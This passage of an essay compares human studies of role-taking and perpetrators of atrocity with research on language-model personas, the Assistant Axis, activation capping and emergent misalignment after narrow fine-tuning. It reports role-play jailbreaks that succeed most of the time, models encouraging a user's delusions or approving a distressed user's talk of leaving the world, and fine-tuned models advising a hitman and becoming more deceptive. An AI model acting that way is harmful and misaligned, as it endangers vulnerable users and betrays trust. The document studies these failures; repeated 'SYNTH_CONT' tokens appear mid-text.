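A partial replication from 1979, which Reicher and Haslam cite, is more informative about the effect of coaching. Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams trained their guards to respect the prisoners as individuals and to include them in decisions. The guards and prisoners then behaved far less aggressively than those at Stanford, although they had been assigned the same roles.

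Even the Stanford guards didn't all behave alike. By Zimbardo's own account, some exploited their power, some sided with the prisoners, and others were tough but fair. The surviving film shows guards and prisoners challenging their roles throughout the study.

So the experiment shows that some ordinary students will mistreat others within days when an authority encourages them. This is closer to Milgram's result than to a finding about roles. Zimbardo also spoke to the guards about what "we" were going to do, inviting them to think of themselves as his collaborators, which fits the idea of engaged followership.

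### The BBC prison study

In December 2001, Reicher and Haslam set up their own institution in a London film studio, and the BBC filmed it. They chose 15 men from 332 applicants and sorted them into five groups of three with similar scores for racism, authoritarianism and belief in social hierarchy. They then randomly chose one man from each group to be a guard. The other ten were prisoners, though one joined only on the fifth day.

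The guards had keys, a punishment cell, and better food. They could hand out or withhold snacks and cigarettes, and put a prisoner on bread and water. The experimenters told them to keep the institution running smoothly and had them write their own rules and punishments. The only guidance they gave on how to treat the prisoners was a ban on violence and a list of some basic rights.

Several guards were wary of using their authority from the first day, and the guards never agreed on how to behave. The prisoners initially competed with one another because the experimenters had said that one of them might become a guard on day three. One prisoner openly wanted the promotion for the luxuries. Once one prisoner had been promoted and the experimenters had ruled out further promotions, the prisoners began to act together, and they eventually overcame the guards. The participants then decided to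 run the place as a commune of equals, but this also failed because they could not deal with members who would not go along with it. By the end of the eighth day, some participants wanted to impose a much harsher regime than the original one, and the others were increasingly willing to put up with it.

Zimbardo (2006), in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, attacked the scientific legitimacy of research made for television. He has a point about the guards, who had good reason to treat prisoners mildly if they expected to be seen on national television. Reicher and Haslam had also selected well-adjusted, sociable men. They ran the study only once, with planned interventions along the way, so it can't show which difference from the Stanford experiment mattered.

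The study still counts against Zimbardo's claim. If cruelty followed naturally from the uniform, television cameras and a pleasant personality shouldn't have been enough to prevent it. The study is weaker support for Reicher and Haslam's own theory, that people come to accept tyranny when their groups fail and leave them powerless. The last days fit that theory, but one group of 15 men could have become harsher for many reasons.

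### Moral answers in character

A user can give a language model a role with one sentence in the prompt. As in the Stanford prison experiment, the assignment often includes guidance on how to play the role. For example, "you are a debt collector who enjoys frightening people" specifies both a job and how to do it.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measures how much roles change a model's moral answers. It uses the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists developed for people. The questionnaire has 30 questions covering five areas: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half ask how relevant some consideration is to right and wrong, and half ask whether the respondent agrees with a moral statement. Each is answered on a scale from 0 to 5.

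Each model answered every question ten times in the role of each of 100 personas, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. Costa and colleagues asked one question at a time so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next token, to a low 0.1.

For persona p and question q, let μ(p,q) be the average of the ten answers and σ(p,q) their standard deviation, a measure of how much they scatter. Moral robustness is the inverse of the average scatter:

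R = 1 / σ̄, where σ̄ = (1/3,000) Σ σ(p,q)

The sum runs over all 3,000 pairs of a persona and a question. Moral susceptibility instead uses the differences between personas. For each question, it takes the standard deviation τ(q) of the 100 persona averages, and then averages over the 30 questions:

τ(q)² = (1/100) Σ (μ(p,q) − μ̄(q))²

S = (1/30) Σ τ(q)

Here μ̄(q) is the average of μ(p,q) over all personas. In a made-up example, a model answers one question about respect for authority three times in each of three roles.

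| Persona (invented) | Answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army sergeant | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shopkeeper | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Anarchist | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average scatter is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or one third, so R = 3. The persona averages are 4, 2 and 0, which lie 2, 0 and 2 points from their mean, so S = √(8/3) ≈ 1.63. If the shopkeeper had answered 2 every time, S would be the same but R would be infinite, so the model would count as perfectly robust even though it still agreed completely with whichever persona it was playing.

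"Robustness" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because it means steadiness within a role. A model could get a high score by playing a fanatic the same way every time. Refusing a role doesn't raise the score, because Costa and colleagues left out of a model's results any persona for which it would not give a valid rating after repeated attempts.

They tested 15 models from six families.

| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
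|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores about 33 times as high as the least robust ones, but dividing by a very small number exaggerates the difference. Both Claude's and Grok 4's answers vary little within a role. Claude's score is what a model would get if, for about 3 per cent of the persona–question pairs, one answer in ten was off by a single point. For Grok 4's score, the equivalent figure is about 95 per cent of the pairs.

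The roles themselves move the answers further. A susceptibility of 0.75 means that a persona's answers typically differ from the average persona's by about three quarters of a point. Individual personas can shift the answers much more. Without a persona, the models rated concerns about authority 2.55 on average, and one persona raised this to 4.58. Another lowered their average for harm from 4.11 to 2.91.

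### Where steadiness and pliability come from

Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to post-training. A model's family accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and larger models are not systematically more robust than smaller ones. Each company post-trains its models in its own way, so they would expect post-training to produce differences between families. They suggest that Claude's training, in which a model repeatedly criticises its own answers against written principles, gives it a clearer picture of how people with different values reason. They don't think this training makes Claude resist personas, since Claude's susceptibility is about average.

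They attribute susceptibility to pre-training because it varies so little between models. The most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores only 1.6 times as high as the least susceptible, GPT-4o Mini, and differences between model families are not statistically significant. Companies pre-train on broadly similar text, so the models would all have learned that sergeants tend to respect authority.

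The first inference is plausible but indirect. Families also differ in their pre-training data and network design, so a family resemblance could come from either stage. The second inference is weaker. Family accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in susceptibility, but with 15 models in six families, chance would produce about 36 per cent on average, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Measuring a base model and the chat model made from it would test both inferences more directly.

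It's also unclear how much of this concerns morality. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one digit will look robust on any question, so asking the same personas how much they like tea would help separate stable moral judgments from general confidence. Susceptibility may mostly measure how well a model follows instructions, because the prompt asks it to answer as somebody else, and most people would think it was playing the roles badly if the anarchist and the sergeant gave the same answers.

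*User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the role to the user. In 12,000 conversations, a simulated user mentioned their profession once, then discussed work in neutral terms for a few messages without expressing a moral opinion. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100.

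Neither model was asked to play a role, but their ratings still depended on the user's profession. Across the 20 professions, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points between the most lenient and the harshest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's varied by 22. GPT-4.1 mini gave cheating its highest rating when the user was a casino pit boss, and Gemini gave it its second highest. But Gemini's rating for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly changed. The ratings varied most for values people already disagree about, which is somewhat reassuring, though giving a rating from 0 to 100 is very different from acting. The ratings also don't show whether the models judged the acts differently or just guessed what each user wanted to hear.

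### The Assistant Axis

Answers alone can't show how far a model has moved from its usual character, so Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined the model's activations, where a persona should leave some trace. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token.

Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. Another model judged whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that ignored the role, then averaged the activations separately for the full and partial performances of each role, so one role could yield two vectors. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. They then found the direction along which these vectors differed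 most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The Assistant, the default persona, lay almost at the consultant end.

They defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction:

v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

A model's position on the axis is the projection of its current activation onto v. A high value means the model is close to its usual character.

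To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted multiples of v while the models were answering. When they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push made it talk about praying to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical when pushed to the extreme.

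Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues gave two base models openings such as "My job is to" and pushed them towards the Assistant end. The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. This supports the idea, from the persona selection model, that post-training builds the Assistant out of characters the network has already learned.

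### Drift in conversation

Lu and colleagues next measured how far the models moved from the Assistant end when nobody tried to move them. They had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, each up to 15 turns long. The target models stayed near the Assistant end in coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

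The models moved furthest in response to messages that pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded that they describe their experiences, asked them to write in a particular author's voice, or confided something painful. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept them in place or brought them back.

In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen was cautious at first but later told the user that they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama approved when a distressed user spoke of leaving the world behind. These were tests with invented users, but the conversations involved no trickery and were of a kind that a lonely person might well have.

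Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message and less on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The word "drift" implies a gradual slide, like the one attributed to Milgram's volunteers, but any such slide may be largely a change in the conversation, as the user and the model encourage each other, the messages become more extreme, and the model responds to each one.

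### Role-play attacks and activation capping

Some users assign roles to get around a model's training. In a role-play attack, the prompt gives the model a character who would willingly help with something harmful, then asks for that help. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of character and request. The attacks succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, whereas the harmful questions without a role succeeded between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time.

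In a separate test with a role in the first message and a harmful question in the second, models that had moved further from the Assistant gave harmful answers more often (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). But distance isn't harmful in itself, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant and the demon was more likely to do harm. Lu and colleagues think that leaving the Assistant's character makes other characters' vices possible, and that the particular role then matters.

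They also tried holding models in place with a method they call activation capping. They choose a minimum value τ for the projection and correct the activation h whenever it falls below that value:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Suppose v has length 1, τ is 4 and the projection has fallen to 1. The minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h and restores the projection to 4. If the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change.

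In Qwen and Llama, capping a band of middle to late layers reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation about consciousness, the capped model no longer encouraged the user's delusions. The capped Llama identified the other user's distress and suggested talking to people.

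This is fairly strong evidence that position on the axis helps cause the harmful behaviour, because the users' messages stayed the same. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same tests they used to measure it. If the reduction applied to the success rates above, at least a quarter of the attacks would still succeed. None of the three models was at the frontier even when the work appeared, and Lu and colleagues tested them without the written reasoning that many current models produce before answering.

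### Who is playing the role

The Stanford volunteers knew they had committed no crime and could ask to leave. In the BBC study, one prisoner's cellmates were planning to move against the guards. He told them he thought the guards did care about them, then promised to back his cellmates all the way. His own view differed from what his role required, and he could weigh the two even though he went along in the end.

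Something similar happens when a model takes on a modest role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. The Assistant was still there, doing an economist's job much as a person would. But a push along the axis was enough to make Qwen say it was born in São Paulo. The network was then simulating a Brazilian economist directly, with no Assistant visible behind the character. This differs from human acting, because even actors who become absorbed in a part don't usually forget where they were born.

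It is an open question whether anything else lies behind the characters. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In the first, which they call the masked shoggoth after a fictional monster, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to further them. In the second, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims. A guard on duty has a private self behind his role, but the Assistant is not such a self in either view. What lies behind the role in the first view is separate from the Assistant and unfamiliar, while in the second the Assistant is one more character, though by far the most practiced.

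A model's tendency to return to the Assistant may be its nearest equivalent to a person's identity outside a role. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it answered a series of unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations went back to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Post-training built this tendency into the parameters, which a role in a prompt can't change. However, the activations went back because the user had changed the subject, not because of any discomfort with the broker's job.

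A person's identity outside a role also affects how they behave in it. Several of the BBC guards were reluctant to act as guards even while they were in uniform. To test whether a model's own identity similarly limits what it does in a role, researchers could give it an unsavoury character and see whether it stays in character for harmless requests and steps out only when an answer would do real damage. Stepping out matters more for a model than for an actor. An actor playing a poisoner can recite a fake recipe, but working instructions for a crime are just as useful to a reader when they come from a fictional criminal.

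The three models usually failed that test without activation capping, as the success rates of the attacks show. With capping, Qwen came closer to passing. It was still willing to play the information broker, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. It could evidently combine the role with the Assistant's scruples, but only while the researchers capped its activations.

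## How training on one narrow wrong spreads

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior more lastingly than assigning it a role in a prompt. Since Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on insecure code could make a model broadly malicious, other researchers have reproduced the effect many times, but they disagree about its cause and how general it is.

### The insecure-code experiment

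Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published the journal version of this work as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They paired each of 6,000 requests for help with code with an answer that consisted only of code with a security hole. For example, when a user asks for a function that copies a file, the answer copies the file but also lets anyone on the computer change the copy, with no mention of this.

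After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what someone fed up with their husband should do. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers excluded the incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20 per cent of the time. It suggested hiring a hitman for the husband, and it told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them woozy.

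The researchers had selected those eight questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. Most answers on either set were harmless, and a model that recommended murder in one answer could recommend marriage counselling in the next. The abstract of the 2025 paper states that all the fine-tuned models behaved inconsistently and sometimes acted aligned.

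Some of this inconsistency depends on format. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, misaligned answers became more common, even in models that had shown no effect with ordinary questions. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model told to be evil. These sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting models gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same layout as the training examples.

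Stronger OpenAI models seemed more susceptible. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did.

Training on insecure code had a different effect from training a model to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did so without becoming malicious in general. A base model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't require prior post-training.

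In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

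Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader returns only a score. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini became broadly misaligned too. A score conveys far less information than a page of bad advice, so they suggest the training drew on something already in the model.

### Evidence about the speaker

According to the persona selection model, a training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person might behave elsewhere.

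Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence could add up. In terms of odds, it says:

odds of malice after an example = odds before × P(example | malicious) / P(example | conscientious)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one. Suppose also that a malicious programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in 80 per cent of answers and a conscientious one in 5 per cent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 16. The probability of malice rises to 14 per cent after one answer, 72 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. These numbers are invented, and training makes the examples more probable rather than performing this calculation, but the effect should be similar if the network already represents both kinds of programmer.

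The calculation puts the probability that the model is playing a villain near 100% after 6,000 examples, but the model still answers most questions harmlessly. Perhaps the examples mainly show what the Assistant is like when someone asks for code, and an ordinary question still elicits much of the original character. That would also explain why asking for Python makes harmful answers more common.

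If the account is right, it should matter whether the harmful words appear to be the Assistant's own. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this without fine-tuning, by putting eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice into a model's context and then asking it other questions. When the advice appeared as demonstrations of how an assistant answers, 32 to 34 per cent of the scored replies were misaligned, compared with about 1 per cent when the same advice appeared as documents. But the demonstrations also set a pattern, and the model may have been continuing it, as some models may have done when they kept pressing the shock button.

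Harmless training data can also produce the effect, which is a problem for the account. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on odd aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent from the first model and 4.5 per cent from the second were misaligned, about the same as other researchers had found after training on bad code. Few people would expect someone who likes ugly music to recommend crime. A defender could reply that people who profess such tastes online are often trolls. That may be true, but if the account can explain the effect of any odd dataset once the results are known, it doesn't predict much.

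### The toxic persona feature

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how active that feature is. Only a few of the 2.1 million features are active at any moment, and people can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

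The researchers compared feature activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Ten features controlled misalignment especially strongly, and the researchers named the strongest one the "toxic persona".

According to OpenAI, the pre-training passages that activate this feature most are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. In one, two German airmen in 1941 laugh about attacking a crowd in the market square at Ashford. Others feature a schemer in fan fiction and a man boasting of his system for seducing women. GPT-4o therefore learned this feature partly from the words of actual perpetrators, as one would expect if models pick up human malice from human writing.

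Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. Subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well after training on bad legal advice. These results are good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, o3-mini's written reasoning occasionally referred to a "bad boy persona". This is weaker evidence, because a model's description of its own workings may be wrong.

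The misalignment probably involves more than one villainous persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of bad answer: dreams of world domination, strict rules about men and women, and speeches rallying a crowd. In Gemma 3, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

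Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for ones that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. This again suggests that to become misaligned, a model has to learn harmful conduct as a way of answering, although the style of model-written text may also matter.

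Persona vectors are a simpler way to find such directions. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. A researcher describes a trait, such as evil, and a program collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

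The same kind of subtraction defines the Assistant Axis. Researchers can add v to strengthen the trait, subtract v to weaken it, or track a model's position along v during training. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors.

Nadaf looked for a persona direction that exists before any harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful. The differences in activation overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing these shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it is unclear whether it would keep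 that behaviour from spreading if the model did learn it.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. Anna Soligo and colleagues showed at the 2026 ICLR conference that this narrow solution exists, but that they had to force training to find it. They did so by penalising changes in the model's answers on other subjects:

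total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ × change in answers on other subjects

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the training examples, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice but stayed well behaved elsewhere.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises three reasons why ordinary training leads to broad misbehaviour rather than misbehaviour on one topic: the broad solution has a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts its pre-training text. This may be because a model that misbehaves only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine, but examples that are all about medicine never reward it for behaving well on other topics. If pre-training has already given the model a general way to represent harmful speakers, it can fit the examples with less learning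 by making the Assistant more like them.

Soligo and colleagues also argued that models trained on different harmful data converge on one direction of general misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the model Olmo, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

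Li and colleagues also deny that the model acquires a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 user prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil did not consistently show this pattern.

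The −0.73 is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. Even so, their result is strong evidence against the idea that a villain replaces the Assistant everywhere. A character whose malice depends on the setting is still possible and would better fit the inconsistent answers.

### Persona-model collapse

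Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a different explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the network's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. Its concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" may start to merge, making every character cruder and less stable. They present this as an addition to the persona selection account, because the Assistant could also turn darker at the same time.

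The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on insecure code, and fine-tuned other copies on secure code. Each version then answered the moral questionnaire from the researchers' earlier study while playing each of 100 personas. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 19 per cent of its answers. This rose to 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code.

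Training also made answers less steady within a role, with moral robustness falling by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code and 60 per cent after secure code. Large swings were more common in GPT-4o after insecure code, when its repeated answers to the same question in the same role differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 persona–question pairs, compared with two pairs after secure code. A failure to follow instructions doesn't alone explain these swings, since GPT-4o trained on insecure code made no mistakes in 300 attempts to look up a number in a table and report it.

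Moral susceptibility rose by 70 per cent on average after training on insecure code, which means that the personas' average answers moved further apart. This is slightly odd for a theory of collapse, since characters that blur together should become more alike. Costa and Vicente interpret the result as a loss of nuance, in which the characters become caricatures but remain distinct.

They found more direct evidence in the activations of one Qwen model, which they recorded for 1,000 personas. They measured how many directions carried most of the differences between personas with the participation ratio:

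PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. PR is 3 if the variation is split equally among three directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. In the final layer, PR was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point.

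Much of the damage seems to come from the fine-tuning method. Even harmless training on secure code cut the same Qwen model's coherence score from 99 to 46 out of 100. Gentler training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice raised susceptibility by only 4 to 16 per cent in two Qwen models, though robustness still fell more than it did after training on good medical advice.

Costa and Vicente found that most of the insecure-code models, when given no role to play, rated every moral concern on the questionnaire highly, including care and fairness. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the ratings for care and fairness dropped. This difference is hard to explain if training on insecure code simply turns a model into a villain. The insecure-code models may have been lying, as a villain might, but rating everything highly looks more like confusion than wickedness.

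### Newer models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets that other researchers had used to produce emergent misalignment. They tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

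Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Δ is the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 50 per cent of its answers before training and 70 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
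| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, which is encouraging, but Gemma still became considerably more deceptive. Qwen may have changed little because of its unusual design. The training method adjusts a small set of added parameters, and in 48 of Qwen's 64 layers these aren't applied to the part of the network that passes information between tokens.

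Size made no clear difference, so the trend that Betley and colleagues saw among OpenAI's models doesn't seem to be general. Training these eight models on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, though it made the models more discriminatory. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, with a single configuration, and other settings might have produced more misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. None of the eight is a leading commercial model, so the results don't show how the strongest current systems would respond.

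### What harming others does to a person

In *The Roots of Evil* (1989), the psychologist Ervin Staub argued that people change through the harm they do. People who commit a minor harm come to think less of the victim and to see themselves as capable of such acts, which makes a greater harm easier. Staub called this a "continuum of destruction" and described it in the Holocaust, the Armenian genocide, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the disappearances in Argentina. Browning's claim that Józefów brutalised the men who shot there is an example, but those policemen also had new orders, more practice and comrades who were doing the same.

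In 2007, Andy Martens and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of killing itself in an experiment with insects. They gave students a machine that appeared to grind up small bugs, though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Some students had to put one bug through it as practice, and others had to put through several. All of them then had a short time to kill as many as they liked. Students who had killed more in practice went on to kill more, but only if they had said they felt some similarity to bugs. Martens and colleagues suggest that killing troubled these students, and that killing more helped them treat it as justified. In 2010 they reported that practice with the machine didn't explain the escalation.

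This is weak support for a theory of genocide. The effect depended on a subgroup of fairly small student samples, so its size is very uncertain. Much of the follow-up work came from the same researchers, and there seems to be no large preregistered replication.

Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s, comes closest to the persona selection account. Bem argued that people often work out their own attitudes by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. A person who has just done something cruel would have new evidence that they are cruel.

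The best-known evidence concerns harmless requests. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. About 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 47 per cent of those who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, which was a different task on a different subject. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who agrees to a first request may come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". However, these groups had only about 20 people each, and later meta-analyses found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between receiving a small first request and agreeing to a later one. If half of all people agree overall, a correlation of 0.15 means about 57 per cent agree after a first request and 43 per cent agree without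 one.

In a larger test in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues had nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories write an essay either against their own opinion or on a neutral subject. Those who argued against their own opinion moved towards the position they had defended. It made no significant difference whether the researchers had stressed that participants were free to refuse. Acting does seem to change attitudes, but the lack of a difference casts doubt on the usual explanations, which are the theory of cognitive dissonance and self-perception theory, under which people should infer little about themselves from a forced act.

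### How far human wrongdoing spreads

Emergent misalignment spreads to subjects unrelated to the original wrong. The human equivalent would be a policeman who came home from shooting Jews in Poland and began giving his neighbours dangerous medical advice.

The record of mass killing contains little of this spread from one wrong to others. In a speech at Posen in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler praised SS officers for staying "decent" while killing Jews, and threatened death to any man who stole even one mark from the victims. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former Nazi doctors, concluded that those at Auschwitz had developed a second self for the camp, which let them still see themselves as good doctors and fathers. In Rwanda, Fujii described men who joined attacks on Tutsi and also helped Tutsi they knew. These people limited their cruelty to certain victims, and sometimes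 to certain places or company.

The restrictions often failed. Theft was common in the camps despite Himmler's threats, and the SS executed Karl Koch, a former commandant of Buchenwald, after convicting him of corruption and murder. Killing also spread from one class of victims to another. About a hundred men from the programme that murdered disabled patients in Germany later staffed the death camps at Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka. But the state sent them there because of their experience, so their careers don't show that killing patients had made them want to kill anyone else.

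Dane Archer and Rosemary Gartner found some evidence of wider spread in homicide records from many countries. After most wars, murder rates rose in the countries that had fought, more often than in countries that had not fought. Murders by women also increased, though few women had been in combat, so soldiers changed by killing can't explain the whole rise. War may have made violence seem more acceptable to everybody.

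The closest human parallel to emergent misalignment seems to be a 2010 laboratory study in which Francesca Gino, Michael Norton and Dan Ariely reported that people wearing sunglasses they believed to be counterfeit cheated more on an unrelated task. But Harvard investigators later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, and it would be unwise to rely on the result without independent replication.

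People may keep their wrongdoing within limits partly because they learn the limits along with the act. The men of Battalion 101 were ordered to kill Jews in occupied Poland, and nobody told them to treat their neighbours in Hamburg the same way. The 6,000 coding examples contain no such limits, since the victim could be any user. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only if a trigger appeared in the request, the models' misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. The difference between people and models may therefore come partly from what researchers chose to teach the models.

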